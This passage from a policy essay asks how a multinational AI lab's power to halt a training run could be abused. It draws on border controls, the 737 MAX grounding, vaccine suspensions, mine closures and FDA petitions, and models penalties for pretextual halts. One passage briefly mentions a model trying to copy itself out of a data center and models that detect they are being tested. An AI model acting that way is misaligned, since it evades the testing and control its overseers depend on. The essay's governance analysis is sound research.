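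The EU's Court of Justice tried to limit border controls in April 2022, in the case of a traveler fined €36 for refusing to show a passport at the Austrian border. It held that a country could not keep controls beyond six months, the limit that then applied, unless it faced a new threat. Two years later, EU lawmakers rewrote the border code to raise the limit to the present two or three years. The reform also added duties to report and assess risks, but it legalized much of what governments had already been doing.

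The Commission must now give an opinion on controls that last more than a year. On June 2, 2026, it issued opinions on nine countries. In *Commission issues opinions on temporary internal border controls in Schengen Area* (2026), it called their concerns "genuine and legitimate", but said police spot checks and vehicle tracking would work as well or better and recommended phasing out the controls. The opinions carry no penalty. In its opinion on the Dutch controls, the European Commission (2026) also noted that the Netherlands had not met the code's requirement to name its authorized crossing points.

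Two months later, Italy imposed controls on air and sea traffic from Spain, citing recent events in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast. The European Commission's *List of border crossing points after reintroduction of internal border control* (2026) shows that Italy had not supplied a list of crossing points either. A week after Italy's controls began, Spain imposed its own on traffic from Italy. Spain cited the movement of migrants within the Schengen area, but the timing makes it look like retaliation.

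Enforcement is weak because each extension burdens the neighbours only slightly, and no government wants to tell another that its fear of terrorism is exaggerated. The governments that might complain also often have controls of their own.

A full halt in a joint lab would provoke more resistance than border checks do, because the checks only slow traffic, while a halt stops the training run and costs every member money each day. Border checks may be more like a partial restriction, such as cutting a model off from outside networks. The members might complain about that but let one government renew it for years.

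### The Boeing 737 MAX

On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. Any country's aviation regulator can ban an aircraft from its own airspace. On March 11, China's regulator ordered the country's airlines to stop flying the plane. On March 12, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said it had found no basis for grounding it. By then, regulators in much of the world were following China. The FAA grounded the plane on March 13, after new satellite data showed that the two flights had behaved alike.

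China was right to ground the plane. Investigators traced both crashes to software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

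A reviewer looking for a pretext could have pointed to China's trade dispute with the US, or to the competing airliner that a Chinese state-owned company was developing. But Chinese airlines flew 96 of the planes, about a quarter of the world's fleet, so the halt was also very expensive for China. The case is a good argument for judging a halt by its evidence, because two similar crashes of a new model within five months were alarming whatever China hoped to gain.

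The end of the grounding is harder to judge. The FAA cleared the modified plane in November 2020, after 20 months, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. China's regulator had technical questions, and some observers suspected that trade politics also contributed to the delay. Since a halt that begins for genuine reasons can be prolonged for doubtful ones, a joint lab's reviewers should judge the decision to continue separately from the decision to stop.

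The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion. In 2020, Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's oversight of manufacturers when it certifies new aircraft, but despite the grounding's cost, the law did not weaken regulators' power to ground planes.

After China's order, other countries could keep flying while their regulators looked at the same evidence and decided for themselves. Nearly all had agreed with China within three days. In a joint lab, the first member to act stops the run for everybody, so the others never make that choice. They could still say publicly whether they would have stopped it too, though their agreement would mean less if governments were copying one another.

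### The AstraZeneca vaccine

European governments copied one another's vaccine suspensions in March 2021. Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine on March 11 after reports of blood clots, one of them fatal. Norway and Iceland followed the same day. Germany, France, Italy and Spain suspended it on March 15, and more than a dozen European countries had done so within a week. Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines agency, called its suspension a political choice, made because other countries, including Germany and France, had suspended the vaccine.

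The halts had some basis. Germany had found seven cases of a rare clot in the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it would have expected about one. No government had anything obvious to gain by halting. Each was interrupting its own vaccination campaign during a deadly wave of infections and could expect blame for the delay.

On March 18, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, found that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks and that it did not raise the overall risk of clots, but the agency could not rule out a link to the rare clots. Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccinations the next day. In April the EMA concluded that these clots were a possible side effect. They affected roughly one vaccinated person in 100,000.

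The governments had noticed a real danger, but for most people it was much smaller than the danger of Covid-19. Several countries later gave the vaccine only to older people, who had more to fear from the disease and less from the clots. Denmark dropped it altogether in April. The Danish authorities said they might have decided otherwise if the epidemic had been worse or they had lacked other vaccines. Governments with the same evidence could reasonably reach different decisions, because a stop did less harm in Denmark than in France.

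Some of the harm outlasted the suspensions. In a YouGov poll published a few days after most countries had resumed using the vaccine, 61% of French respondents thought it was unsafe, up from 43% in February. Some of that fear may have come from news of the clots, which people would have heard anyway. Still, when a regulator stops something and then declares it safe, some people will remain unconvinced.

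With the vaccine, people could die whether regulators wrongly stopped its use or wrongly continued it, which made a precautionary stop much harder to justify than it is in the standing example. A joint lab would be in that position only if its model were urgently needed, for example to design a drug during an epidemic. The lab would also find it harder to tell whether the alarm was justified. The EMA could count clots among millions of people who had already received the vaccine, but an unfinished model has no comparable record.

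### Coal mines

American mine inspectors can close a surface coal mine on the spot. A 1977 law requires the secretary of the interior to order an immediate stop if an inspection finds a violation that puts the public in immediate danger or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm. The inspectors have no stake in a rival mine and don't profit from the closure.

The mining company can immediately ask for temporary relief, and the secretary must answer within five days. The order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the site. These limits happen to match the five-day review and the 30-day halt in the running example.

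Mining companies in Virginia argued that closing a mine before a hearing was unconstitutional, and a federal district court agreed. Inspectors had issued three stop orders against one company, which won on appeal each time, but only after losing a significant amount of money. The district judge thought the criteria for closing a mine were too subjective and wanted the secretary to answer requests for relief within 24 hours.

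In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Due process ordinarily requires a hearing before the government takes valuable property, but the Court had long made an exception for emergencies. It cited the 1972 Buffalo Creek disaster in West Virginia, in which a coal-waste dam collapsed, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. The Court held that a prompt hearing after a stop order and the right to go to court were enough to protect the companies.

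The Court also found the criteria clear enough. Under the law, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone can fix the problem. For death or serious injury, the test is whether a rational person would refuse to stay exposed for as long as the repair would take. This test would translate well to a joint lab, where a reviewer could ask whether a rational government would let training continue for as long as it would take to investigate the alarm.

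The Court took the three overturned orders as evidence that the review worked. It added that a pattern of abuse might make a different case, but that three reversals were "far from sufficient" to establish one. That is sensible, but the opinion gives no total for the orders inspectors had issued. Three reversals would be alarming out of five orders but not out of 500. A joint lab should therefore keep a public record of every halt and its outcome, so that its members can tell a pattern of abuse from a few mistakes.

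The companies had not shown that a 24-hour answer was feasible, so the Court kept the five-day limit. The difference would matter more in a joint lab, where four extra days would cost $400 million. The ruling also depends on the Court's trust in mine inspectors, who work for a neutral government and have nothing to gain from a closure. A joint lab could not assume that a member with its own AI industry had nothing to gain from a halt.

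### What separates heavy abuse from light

The table compares the six powers on the features that seem to matter most.

| Stop power | Gain to whoever stops | Length of a stop | Time to a ruling | Repeat stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drug stay | Very large | Up to 30 months | About two years | Frequent enough for Congress to limit them |
| Contract protest | Moderate, for incumbents | Usually under 100 days | 42 days on average | Possible after a new award |
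| Schengen controls | Political | Up to six months, renewable | No binding ruling | Routine |
| 737 MAX grounding | Possible for China, at a high cost | 20 months in the US, nearly four years in China | Each regulator ruled for itself | None |
| Vaccine suspension | None apparent | Four days in the largest countries | Three days after they stopped | Uncommon |
| Mine closure | None | 30 days without a hearing | Five days for temporary relief | Needs a new violation |

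Private gain explains much of the difference in how these powers were used. The drug companies had the most to gain and produced some of the clearest abuse, while the vaccine regulators and mine inspectors seem to have made honest mistakes at worst. But incumbent contractors can also profit from a stop, and companies protest fewer than one in 60 defense procurements. This is partly because most procurements have no disappointed incumbent, whereas every drug in the FTC's study had a brand-name company with sales to protect. Contractors may also hesitate to annoy a customer they hope to work for again.

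The length of the stop probably matters too. A contractor can expect a few weeks of extra work, while a drug company could expect years of extra sales. In the Intelsat for AGI plan, an average small founder that values a month's delay at $60 million gains about $4 million from a 30-day halt after paying its share of the cost. If a reviewer lifts the halt after five days, and the value and the cost shrink in proportion, the founder gains less than $1 million, which is too little to justify a quarrel with eight allies. If the founder's own AI program needs at least a month to catch up, a five-day halt may be worth nothing to it, in which case it loses $9 million.

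A fast review does little good if the same party can stop the work again. The border controls are the best evidence. No company profits from them and each notification has an end date, but governments have renewed them for more than ten years because an extension doesn't need approval from anyone who could refuse it. Congress fixed the same weakness in the drug law by keeping the first stay automatic and abolishing later ones.

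The six cases suggest that a joint lab should be more suspicious of a second halt than of a first. They are too few to show how much each feature contributes, especially since the powers differ in many other ways.

A flat ban on renewals would be too strict, however. Boeing and the regulators needed 20 months to make the 737 MAX safe, and a grounding that expired after 30 days would have put passengers back on a plane with a known fault. The lab could instead let any member stop a run for up to 30 days, subject to a quick review, and require the reviewers' approval for every day after that. To get an extension, the member would have to show new evidence or a fault that the engineers had not yet fixed.

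## When do penalties deter false halts without deterring real ones?

If any member can stop a run for 30 days and needs approval only to extend the halt, it loses very little the first time it halts a run on a pretext. A penalty imposed afterward could leave the member worse off than if it had not halted the run. But the same penalty will sometimes fall on an honest government. It must be large enough to deter abuse and small enough not to discourage genuine halts, and sometimes no penalty meets both conditions.

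### The smallest penalty that works

The economic theory of deterrence starts from Becker's assumption, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), that people commit an offense when they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and resources. A higher chance of conviction or a harsher punishment therefore makes the offense less attractive.

Let A be a member's gain from a pretextual halt, net of its share of the cost of the idle chips. Let q be the chance that the lab catches and punishes the pretext, and S the size of the penalty. The member expects to lose qS, so the penalty deters the halt only if S is greater than A/q.

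If a month's delay is worth $1 billion to the member and q, the chance that a false halt is penalized, is 20%, the penalty must exceed $5 billion to deter one. If the lab only took back the $1 billion, the member would still gain $800 million on average. Everyone can see a halt, but q is low because the reviewer has to prove the member's motive.

### The largest penalty an honest member will risk

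Let B be the personal benefit an honest member expects from a halt, and f the chance that the lab wrongly punishes a genuine one. The member will halt only if B is greater than the expected penalty, fS, so S must stay below B/f.

Suppose the member thinks there is a 10% chance that the run is dangerous, and would bear 4% of the $100 billion loss from letting a dangerous run continue. Then B is 10% of $4 billion, or $400 million. If f is 5%, the penalty must stay below $8 billion. Any amount between $5 billion and $8 billion deters the false halt without deterring this member's real one. At $6 billion, the abuser faces an expected penalty of $1.2 billion for a gain of $1 billion, while the honest member faces an expected penalty of $300 million for an expected benefit of $400 million.

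The member doesn't know in advance whether its halt is genuine or mistaken, so this calculation uses the same f for both. A tribunal would probably punish mistaken halts more often. A member that thinks there is a 10% chance of danger expects to be mistaken nine times in ten, so whether it dares to halt depends largely on how the tribunal treats honest mistakes.

A suitable penalty exists only if q/f is greater than A/B. In this example, the lab must be more than 2.5 times as likely to punish an abuser as an honest member. If q falls to 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to deter false halts and stay below $8 billion to avoid deterring real ones, so no penalty works.

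Becker showed that a state can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more harshly, provided offenders care only about their average loss. A joint lab could try this by investigating a random half of all halts. That would halve both q and f and move the range to $10–16 billion. But it would not create a range where none existed, because q/f would stay the same.

The range is also narrower than it looks. If the honest member must pay 4% of the $3 billion halt, its benefit falls to $280 million and the upper limit to $5.6 billion. The limit also protects only members that put the danger at 10% or more, although the lab should honor an unchecked halt that has just a 2.9% chance of being genuine. Even without the cost of the chips, a $5 billion penalty would deter an honest member that put the danger at 5% from calling a halt that would have saved the world about $2.2 billion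 on average.

### Why the honest member has so little at stake

If the chance of danger is 10%, a halt prevents an expected loss of $10 billion, but the halting member would have borne only $400 million of that. If the member gave equal weight to everyone's losses, it would be willing to risk a penalty of up to $200 billion.

Companies face a milder version of this problem. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that mistakes by courts make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages innovation and other useful activity. The loss is greatest where society gains more from the activity than the company does. They suggest gathering some information about risk in advance and basing safety standards on it. A treaty could similarly state what evidence counts as good faith, so that a government knows before it halts whether it is safe from punishment.

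A fixed penalty would most easily deter small members from real halts. A member that would bear only 0.5% of the loss has a B of $50 million, so any penalty above $1 billion would deter it from a real halt. A $1 billion penalty would deter only pretexts worth less than $200 million. But a small country would probably also gain less from a pretext, so the treaty could scale the penalty to the size of each member's economy.

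Fining members for every false halt, whatever their motives, would be much worse. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that a fine equal to the harm can lead people to act correctly regardless of fault. In their basic model, the offender receives the whole benefit of the act, so the fine makes the offender weigh the full benefit against the full harm. A halting member receives only 4% of the benefit. If it had to pay $3 billion for each false halt, it would stop a run only if it thought the danger was at least 43% likely.

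Some people will reply that a government that fears for its country's survival will not care about a fine. In the running example, a member that puts the chance of danger at 10% puts the chance of disaster at about 1%. If that disaster would cost its own country $10 trillion, B is $100 billion and the upper limit is $2 trillion, so no plausible penalty would deter that member from halting.

I think this reply is correct for governments that expect extinction and act on that belief. It doesn't cover a model that might cause $1 trillion of damage, mostly in other countries. It also assumes that ministers act in their country's interest, but a minister who orders a halt could have to answer for a $6 billion fine within a year, while voters may never learn of a disaster that the halt prevented.

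### Mistakes by the tribunal

Both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence, a point that Polinsky and Shavell credit to a 1986 article by Png. Suppose the authorities always detect an act but fail to punish a guilty person with probability εA and wrongly punish an innocent one with probability εC. The offense then pays if

gain > (1 − εA − εC) × fine.

A wrongful conviction weakens deterrence because behaving well no longer guarantees safety, so there is less to lose by behaving badly.

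This doesn't help a member with no honest reason to halt, since it can avoid all risk by leaving the run alone. But suppose a member has already stopped the run for an honest reason and considers refusing to resume until it gets a larger share of the profits. Refusing would raise its chance of punishment from 5% to 20%. Because that adds only 15 percentage points of risk, the penalty must exceed about $6.7 billion to deter a $1 billion demand.

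Raising the penalty to make up for mistakes drives people away from the lawful activity too. Png's remedy was to subsidize that activity. For a joint lab, this would mean rewarding a member whose halt turns out to have stopped a dangerous run.

Suppose reviewers can confirm the danger in 60% of genuine halts. A member who sees a 10% chance of danger then has a 6% chance of collecting the reward. When q is 10% and no penalty works, a reward of about $1.7 billion would raise B to $500 million and the upper limit to $10 billion, just meeting the lower limit. The reward would have to be slightly larger because an abuser might occasionally stop a dangerous run by luck, but it would still be small compared with the $100 billion loss that the halt prevented.

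Fear of punishment may also make a member wait when it should halt training. Polinsky and Shavell describe how people take excessive precautions if a court might misjudge whether they met the legal standard. Suppose a member could cut its risk of wrongful punishment from 5% to 1% by waiting ten days for another test. With a $6 billion penalty, waiting saves it $240 million on average. If the member believes there is a 10% chance that the run is dangerous, ten more days of training add only $40 million to its own expected losses but $1 billion to the world's. The member therefore waits, and if the run is dangerous, the halt comes ten days late.

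More accurate judgments help in all these cases. *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) examines why reducing legal error has social value and how error affects the best size of a sanction. The table shows how much accuracy matters in the running example, where A is $1 billion and B is $400 million.

| Chance of punishing a pretext (q) | Chance of punishing an honest halt (f) | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below | Does any penalty work? |
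|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | $5 billion | $8 billion | Yes |
| 20% | 10% | $5 billion | $4 billion | No |
| 10% | 5% | $10 billion | $8 billion | No |
| 10% | 2.5% | $10 billion | $16 billion | Yes |

A tribunal usually can't improve both figures just by changing its standard of proof. If it demands stronger evidence of bad faith, it will punish fewer honest members (lowering f) but also fewer abusers (lowering q). A stricter standard helps only if f falls by a larger proportion than q.

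Attitudes to risk also matter. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in which raising the chance of conviction usually deterred more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. In his model, this means offenders like risk. Governments may differ from criminals, but if those that abuse halts are more willing to take risks than the honest ones, a huge fine that is rarely imposed will deter the honest ones more. Spending money on investigators would then be better than raising the fine.

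### When the lab can recover only part of the gain

So far the lab has been able to impose any penalty it likes. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study what happens when a penalty can take back only part of the gain. An agency awards a prize, such as a grant, and each applicant privately knows how much good it would do with the prize. The agency chooses a winner based on the applicants' claims, then learns the truth and can destroy a fraction c of a liar's gain.

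If the agency picks the strongest claim, applicants with weak cases will exaggerate, because they would otherwise have almost no chance. Those with better cases must then exaggerate too. Everybody ends up making the strongest possible claim, so the agency's choice is effectively random. To keep applicants honest, the agency must give the weakest claim at least 1 − c times the chance of the strongest. It therefore has to reward some applicants with weak cases and limit the advantage of those with the best.

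A joint lab would meet this problem if it allowed longer halts for more serious dangers. Suppose it can never take more than the $1 billion a member gained, and it catches 20% of liars. It then recovers 20% of the gain on average, so c is 20%. Assume also that the value of a halt is proportional to its length. If a report of severe danger earns a 30-day halt, a report of mild concern must earn at least 24 days, or members with mild concerns would report them as severe. The lab would therefore have to grant halts of nearly the same length for mild and severe dangers.

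The lab is probably worse off than the agency, because the agency eventually learns the truth about the winner, while a reviewer may never find out how worried a government really was.

If penalties can exceed the gain, the lab can check less often. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, describe a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest some of them. If a cheat can lose only the grade, the teacher must retest every student who claims full marks to be sure of removing the incentive to lie. If a cheat can also lose nine times that grade, retesting one in ten of those students is enough. These figures assume that the retest is always right. Meir and colleagues found the problem much harder when it isn't, and an inquiry into a government's motives would be very unreliable.

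### Can anyone make a government pay?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal scholar Steven Shavell (1984) proposed four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause. They are who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer can pay, whether the wrongdoer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. For a joint lab, screening a halt in advance corresponds to regulation, and punishing abuse afterward corresponds to liability.

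Liability works well when the person taking a risk knows more about it than a regulator, because the threat of paying damages gives them a reason to use what they know. A halting member knows its own motives and secret evidence better than any reviewer, which favors penalties. But the lab's engineers probably know more about the model than the member does, which favors screening the halt in advance.

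**Ability to pay.** Lawyers call a wrongdoer "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for the harm it has done. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) discusses this problem. Most of the governments in the Intelsat for AGI plan could afford $5 billion, but they might refuse to pay it. The lab could then take the money from the member's investment. If the project is worth $500 billion, the average small founder's stake is worth about $9.4 billion, which covers every penalty in the example's range. The founders would have to agree to this in the treaty, and the smallest founders might hold much less than the average.

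**Escaping punishment.** Many wrongdoers avoid lawsuits because their victims don't know who harmed them. The victims of a halt know which member stopped the run but may be unable to punish it. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, the US could veto its own punishment. A smaller member could escape by leaving the project before the verdict, unless leaving meant forfeiting its stake. Forfeiture would be especially important for a government that had already decided to leave, since it would not care about losing its votes or its reputation within the lab.

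*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) argues that negligence rules cost less to enforce because they require investigations only after harm has occurred, while regulators must also inspect people who never hurt anyone. A joint lab would save much less by punishing abuse afterward, because a screening panel would also have nothing to do until a member asked for a halt. Cost shouldn't decide the matter anyway, since a $50 million inquiry would cost only as much as half a day of idle chips.

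Shavell concluded that liability works well for ordinary accidents, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. A false halt looks more like an ordinary accident, since the damage is limited and measurable and the victims are known. This is a good argument for penalties against members that will pay them, but not for relying on penalties against the US, because the other members could not enforce them.

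### Fines, votes, switches and expulsion

The lab could fine an abusive member, suspend its votes, take away its right to halt, or expel it. No joint lab has tried any of these, so the comparison in the table is theoretical.

| Penalty | Would the lab carry it out? | How much would it chill honest members? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Yes, if the lab already holds the money | Depends on its size and the tribunal's accuracy |
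| Loss of votes | Easily against a small member, hardly ever against the US | Little for a small member |
| Loss of the halt right | Yes, if the lab controls the switch | Little, unless the member needs the switch for protection |
| Expulsion | Only against a member the lab can do without | A great deal |

Becker prefers fines because whatever the offender loses, somebody else receives, so society as a whole loses almost nothing. Most other punishments also hurt the people who impose them. The other members would therefore be more willing to impose a fine than to expel a partner.

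Members might be too willing to convict if they share the fine. If eight members split a $6 billion fine equally, each would receive $750 million for finding the ninth guilty. That could easily raise the chance of a wrongful conviction from 5% to 10%, and at 10% no penalty in the running example deters false halts without also deterring real ones. The treaty should send the money to somebody who has no say in the verdict.

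**Loss of votes** would matter little to the small founders in the Intelsat for AGI plan, because the US can make ordinary decisions without them. They would be hurt more if they no longer counted toward the number of founders needed for major decisions, but neither loss is likely to outweigh a $1 billion gain.

**Loss of the halt right** is a weak deterrent. A member that wants the right only to halt runs on a pretext has no reason to save it, because the member profits only by using the right. With a 20% chance of getting caught each time, such a member would halt the run five times on average before losing the right, costing the lab $15 billion. The penalty does stop later abuse, and it would probably deter few honest warnings about a model, because an honest member expects to need the right only rarely.

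Taking away a member's switch also removes a safeguard. How much the lab loses depends on what the remaining members would notice. If each member has an even chance of noticing a dangerous run, as in the earlier example, going from nine switches to eight adds only about $6 million a year to expected losses, but going from two to one adds $750 million. Going from nine to eight would add much more if the punished member had a source of intelligence that the others lacked.

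A small member might also keep quiet about a dangerous model to avoid losing its protection against an American takeover. And if a majority could take switches away, the US could find one member after another guilty of bad faith until no other member could stop the run. Suspending only the right to halt over a model's danger, and only for a fixed period, would be safer because every member would keep its switch for use against a takeover.

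**Expulsion** is the least believable threat against an important member. Development agencies regularly bar dishonest contractors from future work. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk mention that the US aid program barred a vendor that had made about $106,000 by tampering with more than 55,000 food baskets meant for Syria. An aid program can buy food from someone else, but a joint lab that expelled the Netherlands would antagonize the home country of ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

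An expelled member would also have little reason to keep its promise not to train frontier models outside the project. If it had stopped the run to help its own AI program catch up, the punishment would let that program compete openly.

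## Why is bad faith hard to prove after a halt?

The lab can't impose any of these penalties until a tribunal finds that the member acted in bad faith. The tribunal must work out what a government was thinking, mostly from documents that government controls. If it seldom succeeds, abusers have little to fear, and a larger penalty may deter honest members from halting too.

### The missing disaster

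If a member stops a dangerous run and engineers fix the fault, the other members see a safe model and a $3 billion bill, just as they would after a false halt. People still argue about the year 2000 computer bug for the same reason. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored years as two digits, at a cost usually put at $300 billion or more, and very little failed on January 1, 2000. Skeptics point to countries such as Italy, which prepared much less and also had few failures. A joint lab would have only one run, so it would have no similar case to compare it with.

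Letting the run continue would not settle whether the halt was genuine either. In the standing example, a dangerous run with 100 days left has about a 9.5% chance of causing a disaster. If a reviewer gives a halt a 10% chance of being genuine, and the lab then lifts it and the run finishes without a disaster, the reviewer should lower that estimate only to 9.1%.

Tests sometimes find a danger before it causes harm, and logs may record a model's attempt to copy itself out of the data center. But tests also miss dangers, especially when a model detects signs that it is being tested. Evidence of danger is weakest for early halts, before the model has done anything alarming, although that is the safest time to stop.

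### Mixed motives, secrets and hindsight

A finding that the run was safe is weak evidence of bad faith, because members who halt in good faith will usually be wrong about the danger. A tribunal needs separate evidence of why the member halted the run.

Evidence about why a government halted training may not point to a single reason. The scientists who wrote a safety warning may be sincere while the minister who acted on it is not, and cabinet members can support the same halt for different reasons.

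The best evidence of bad faith would be the accused government's cabinet papers and private messages, but few governments would let a foreign tribunal search them. A refusal proves little by itself, because an honest government might refuse in order to protect a spy, and a dishonest one might give the same excuse.

Hindsight distorts how the tribunal judges the evidence it does get. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24% of people asked beforehand said a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, but 57% of those told that a flood had happened called the city negligent for not taking the precaution. After a halt, hindsight could lead to mistakes in both directions. Reviewers who know that the run was safe may think the danger was never plausible and convict an honest member. If the run turns out to be dangerous, they may credit foresight to a member that called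 the halt only because it wanted a data center.

### A worked example

Suppose that of every 100 halts, 10 are genuine, 60 are mistaken and 30 are pretextual. For simplicity, all the pretextual halts are on safe runs. Reviewers always clear a safe run, but they also clear 40% of dangerous ones because they can't find the fault.

The tribunal then checks whether the halt came soon after the member lost a contract or an important vote. Suppose this is true of 40% of pretextual halts and 10% of honest ones. The tribunal also checks whether the member has a rival AI program at home, which is true of 80% of the abusers and 40% of the honest members. All these figures are invented.

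| What the tribunal knows | Pretextual halts that fit | Honest halts that fit | Chance of a pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a member halted | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Reviewers cleared the run | 30 | 64 | 32% |
| The date is also suspicious | 12 | 6.4 | 65% |
| The member also has a rival program | 9.6 | 2.6 | 79% |

A finding that the run was safe is weak evidence of a pretext, much weaker than the date. Even if reviewers never missed a danger, the finding would raise the chance of a pretext only to 33%, because members who stop a safe run have usually made an honest mistake.

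American courts often require "clear and convincing" evidence for serious civil accusations such as fraud. The standard has no official percentage, but Judge Jack Weinstein surveyed his colleagues on a New York federal court in 1978, and those who gave a figure put it between 60% and 75%. With all three pieces of evidence, the example meets even the 75% standard.

It passes only because of some generous assumptions. The table treats the date and the rival program as independent clues, but a country with its own AI industry will probably also lose more contracts. If honest members with rival programs halt on suspicious dates 20% of the time, instead of 10%, the rival program adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 65%. Abusers can also wait for a less suspicious date. If only 20% of them halt on a suspicious date, and the clues are independent, the final estimate is also 65%.

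The share of all halts that are pretextual matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is. If 10% of halts are pretextual and 80% are mistaken, the three clues together imply a 49% chance that a given halt was pretextual. That chance rises to 90% if 50% are pretextual and 40% are mistaken. A tribunal that already distrusts the members would therefore convict on evidence that a more trusting one would find inadequate.

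A worse problem is that relying on these clues may deter honest members from halting. An honest member that has a rival program and has just lost a contract knows before it halts that these facts will count against it. If it sees a 10% chance of danger, it should expect a 94% chance that reviewers will clear the run and the tribunal will then convict it. It would probably keep quiet, however low the overall rate of wrongful convictions is.

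A leaked memo admitting the real reason for a halt would be far stronger evidence. Suppose such a memo surfaces after 5% of pretextual halts, and something that looks like one surfaces after 0.1% of honest halts. Together with a clean safety finding, the memo would raise the chance that the halt was pretextual to 96%. But no memo would surface after the other 95% of pretextual halts.

### Petitions to delay generic drugs

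The FDA has had to judge whether drug companies raise safety concerns in order to delay competitors. Anyone can file a *citizen petition* asking the agency to withhold approval from a drug. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to deny a petition summarily if the company filed it mainly to delay a competitor and it doesn't raise valid scientific or regulatory issues "on its face", according to the text of the law quoted by RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. So the FDA can't summarily deny a petition that raises a real safety issue, even if the company's motive is selfish.

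The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* covers 265 petitions that the agency resolved under this law in fiscal years 2008 to 2023. The agency denied 189 of them (71%), granted 10, granted 58 in part, and recorded eight as withdrawn. In 2019 it promised to report any petition it judged to be mainly for delay. It reported none for 2020 or 2021, one for 2022 and none for 2023. The trade publication Pink Sheet thought the 2022 case was the first of its kind, which would make it the only one among the 265 petitions.

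Par Sterile Products filed that petition on November 8, 2021. Par sold Vasostrict, a drug for dangerously low blood pressure. Endpoints News' *FDA seeks FTC action after rejecting petition to block first generics* reports that the drug brought in more than $780 million in 2020, or about $2.1 million a day, so even a short delay would have been valuable. Par argued that the acidity of a generic version made by Eagle Pharmaceuticals could move outside its permitted range during storage. The FDA denied the petition 37 days after Par filed it and approved the generic the same day.

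The FDA inferred Par's purpose from the petition itself. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Slams Citizen Petition*, the agency objected that Par had offered no evidence of the drift. Par had relied on the facts each side proposed in a patent trial against Eagle and had not addressed the court's findings, which rejected the argument. A joint lab's tribunal could look for similar omissions, such as a member submitting one alarming test and leaving out ten reassuring ones.

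Par denied any anticompetitive purpose and said the court had never seen data on the batches that mattered. Even in this case, the FDA wrote only that it "would have grounds" to deny the petition for delay, so it is unclear whether the agency formally used its summary power.

The agency usually doesn't have to judge motive because it can deny a weak petition on scientific grounds. It also can't delay a generic drug because of a petition unless it finds that the delay is necessary to protect public health. A joint lab could likewise lift a halt without judging the motive of the member that called it.

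The FDA can't fine a company for a petition, so it referred Par to the FTC. By then the FTC had brought only one case over such petitions, according to Pink Sheet. In 2017 it sued a subsidiary of the drug company Shire over more than 40 filings, including 24 petitions. A court dismissed the case because the filings had stopped almost five years earlier and the FTC had not shown that the company was about to break the law again. A joint lab's treaty would need to allow penalties for past halts, or an abuser could avoid punishment by no longer calling them.

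The FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* repeats the agency's concern that the law does not discourage petitions filed mainly for delay. Yet the number of petitions the agency resolved fell from 28 in 2017 to three in 2023. The agency suggests that its September 2019 guidance on how it would judge a company's purpose may have contributed. But the number had already fallen to eight in the fiscal year that ended that month. Companies may have reacted to the draft guidance of October 2018, or the decline may have had another cause.

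### Hidden purposes at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict some rights for particular reasons, such as public safety. Article 18 forbids them to use those restrictions for any other purpose. The European Court of Human Rights therefore has to decide whether a government's stated reason was its real one.

For years the Court presumed good faith and demanded "incontrovertible and direct" evidence of bad faith. *The Travaux Préparatoires and Progressive Treaty Interpretation* (Finnerty and Çalı, 2025) lists only six violations that the Court found under this standard, the first in 2004. In that case, *Gusinskiy v. Russia*, a minister had endorsed a written agreement to drop fraud charges against a media owner if he sold his company to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom, and few governments put such a bargain in writing.

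The Court changed its approach in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). Georgia had detained Ivane Merabishvili, a former prime minister, on charges including embezzlement. One night, officials secretly took him from his cell so that the chief prosecutor could question him about another politician's death and a former president's finances. The Court accepted that the detention had begun for a proper reason and found no evidence of another purpose in the nearly seven months before the questioning. By then, however, the original reasons for holding him had weakened, and the main purpose had become to get information from him.

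The test in *Merabishvili* is which purpose was predominant, meaning the one that really drove the authorities. A government violates Article 18 if its proper reason is only a cover, but not if it acts mainly for that reason while also hoping for some other advantage. For a joint lab, this would protect a member that stopped a run mainly because of an alarming test result, even if its industry ministry was pleased. It would also let a tribunal rule against a member that halted honestly but then refused to resume until it got a larger share of the profits.

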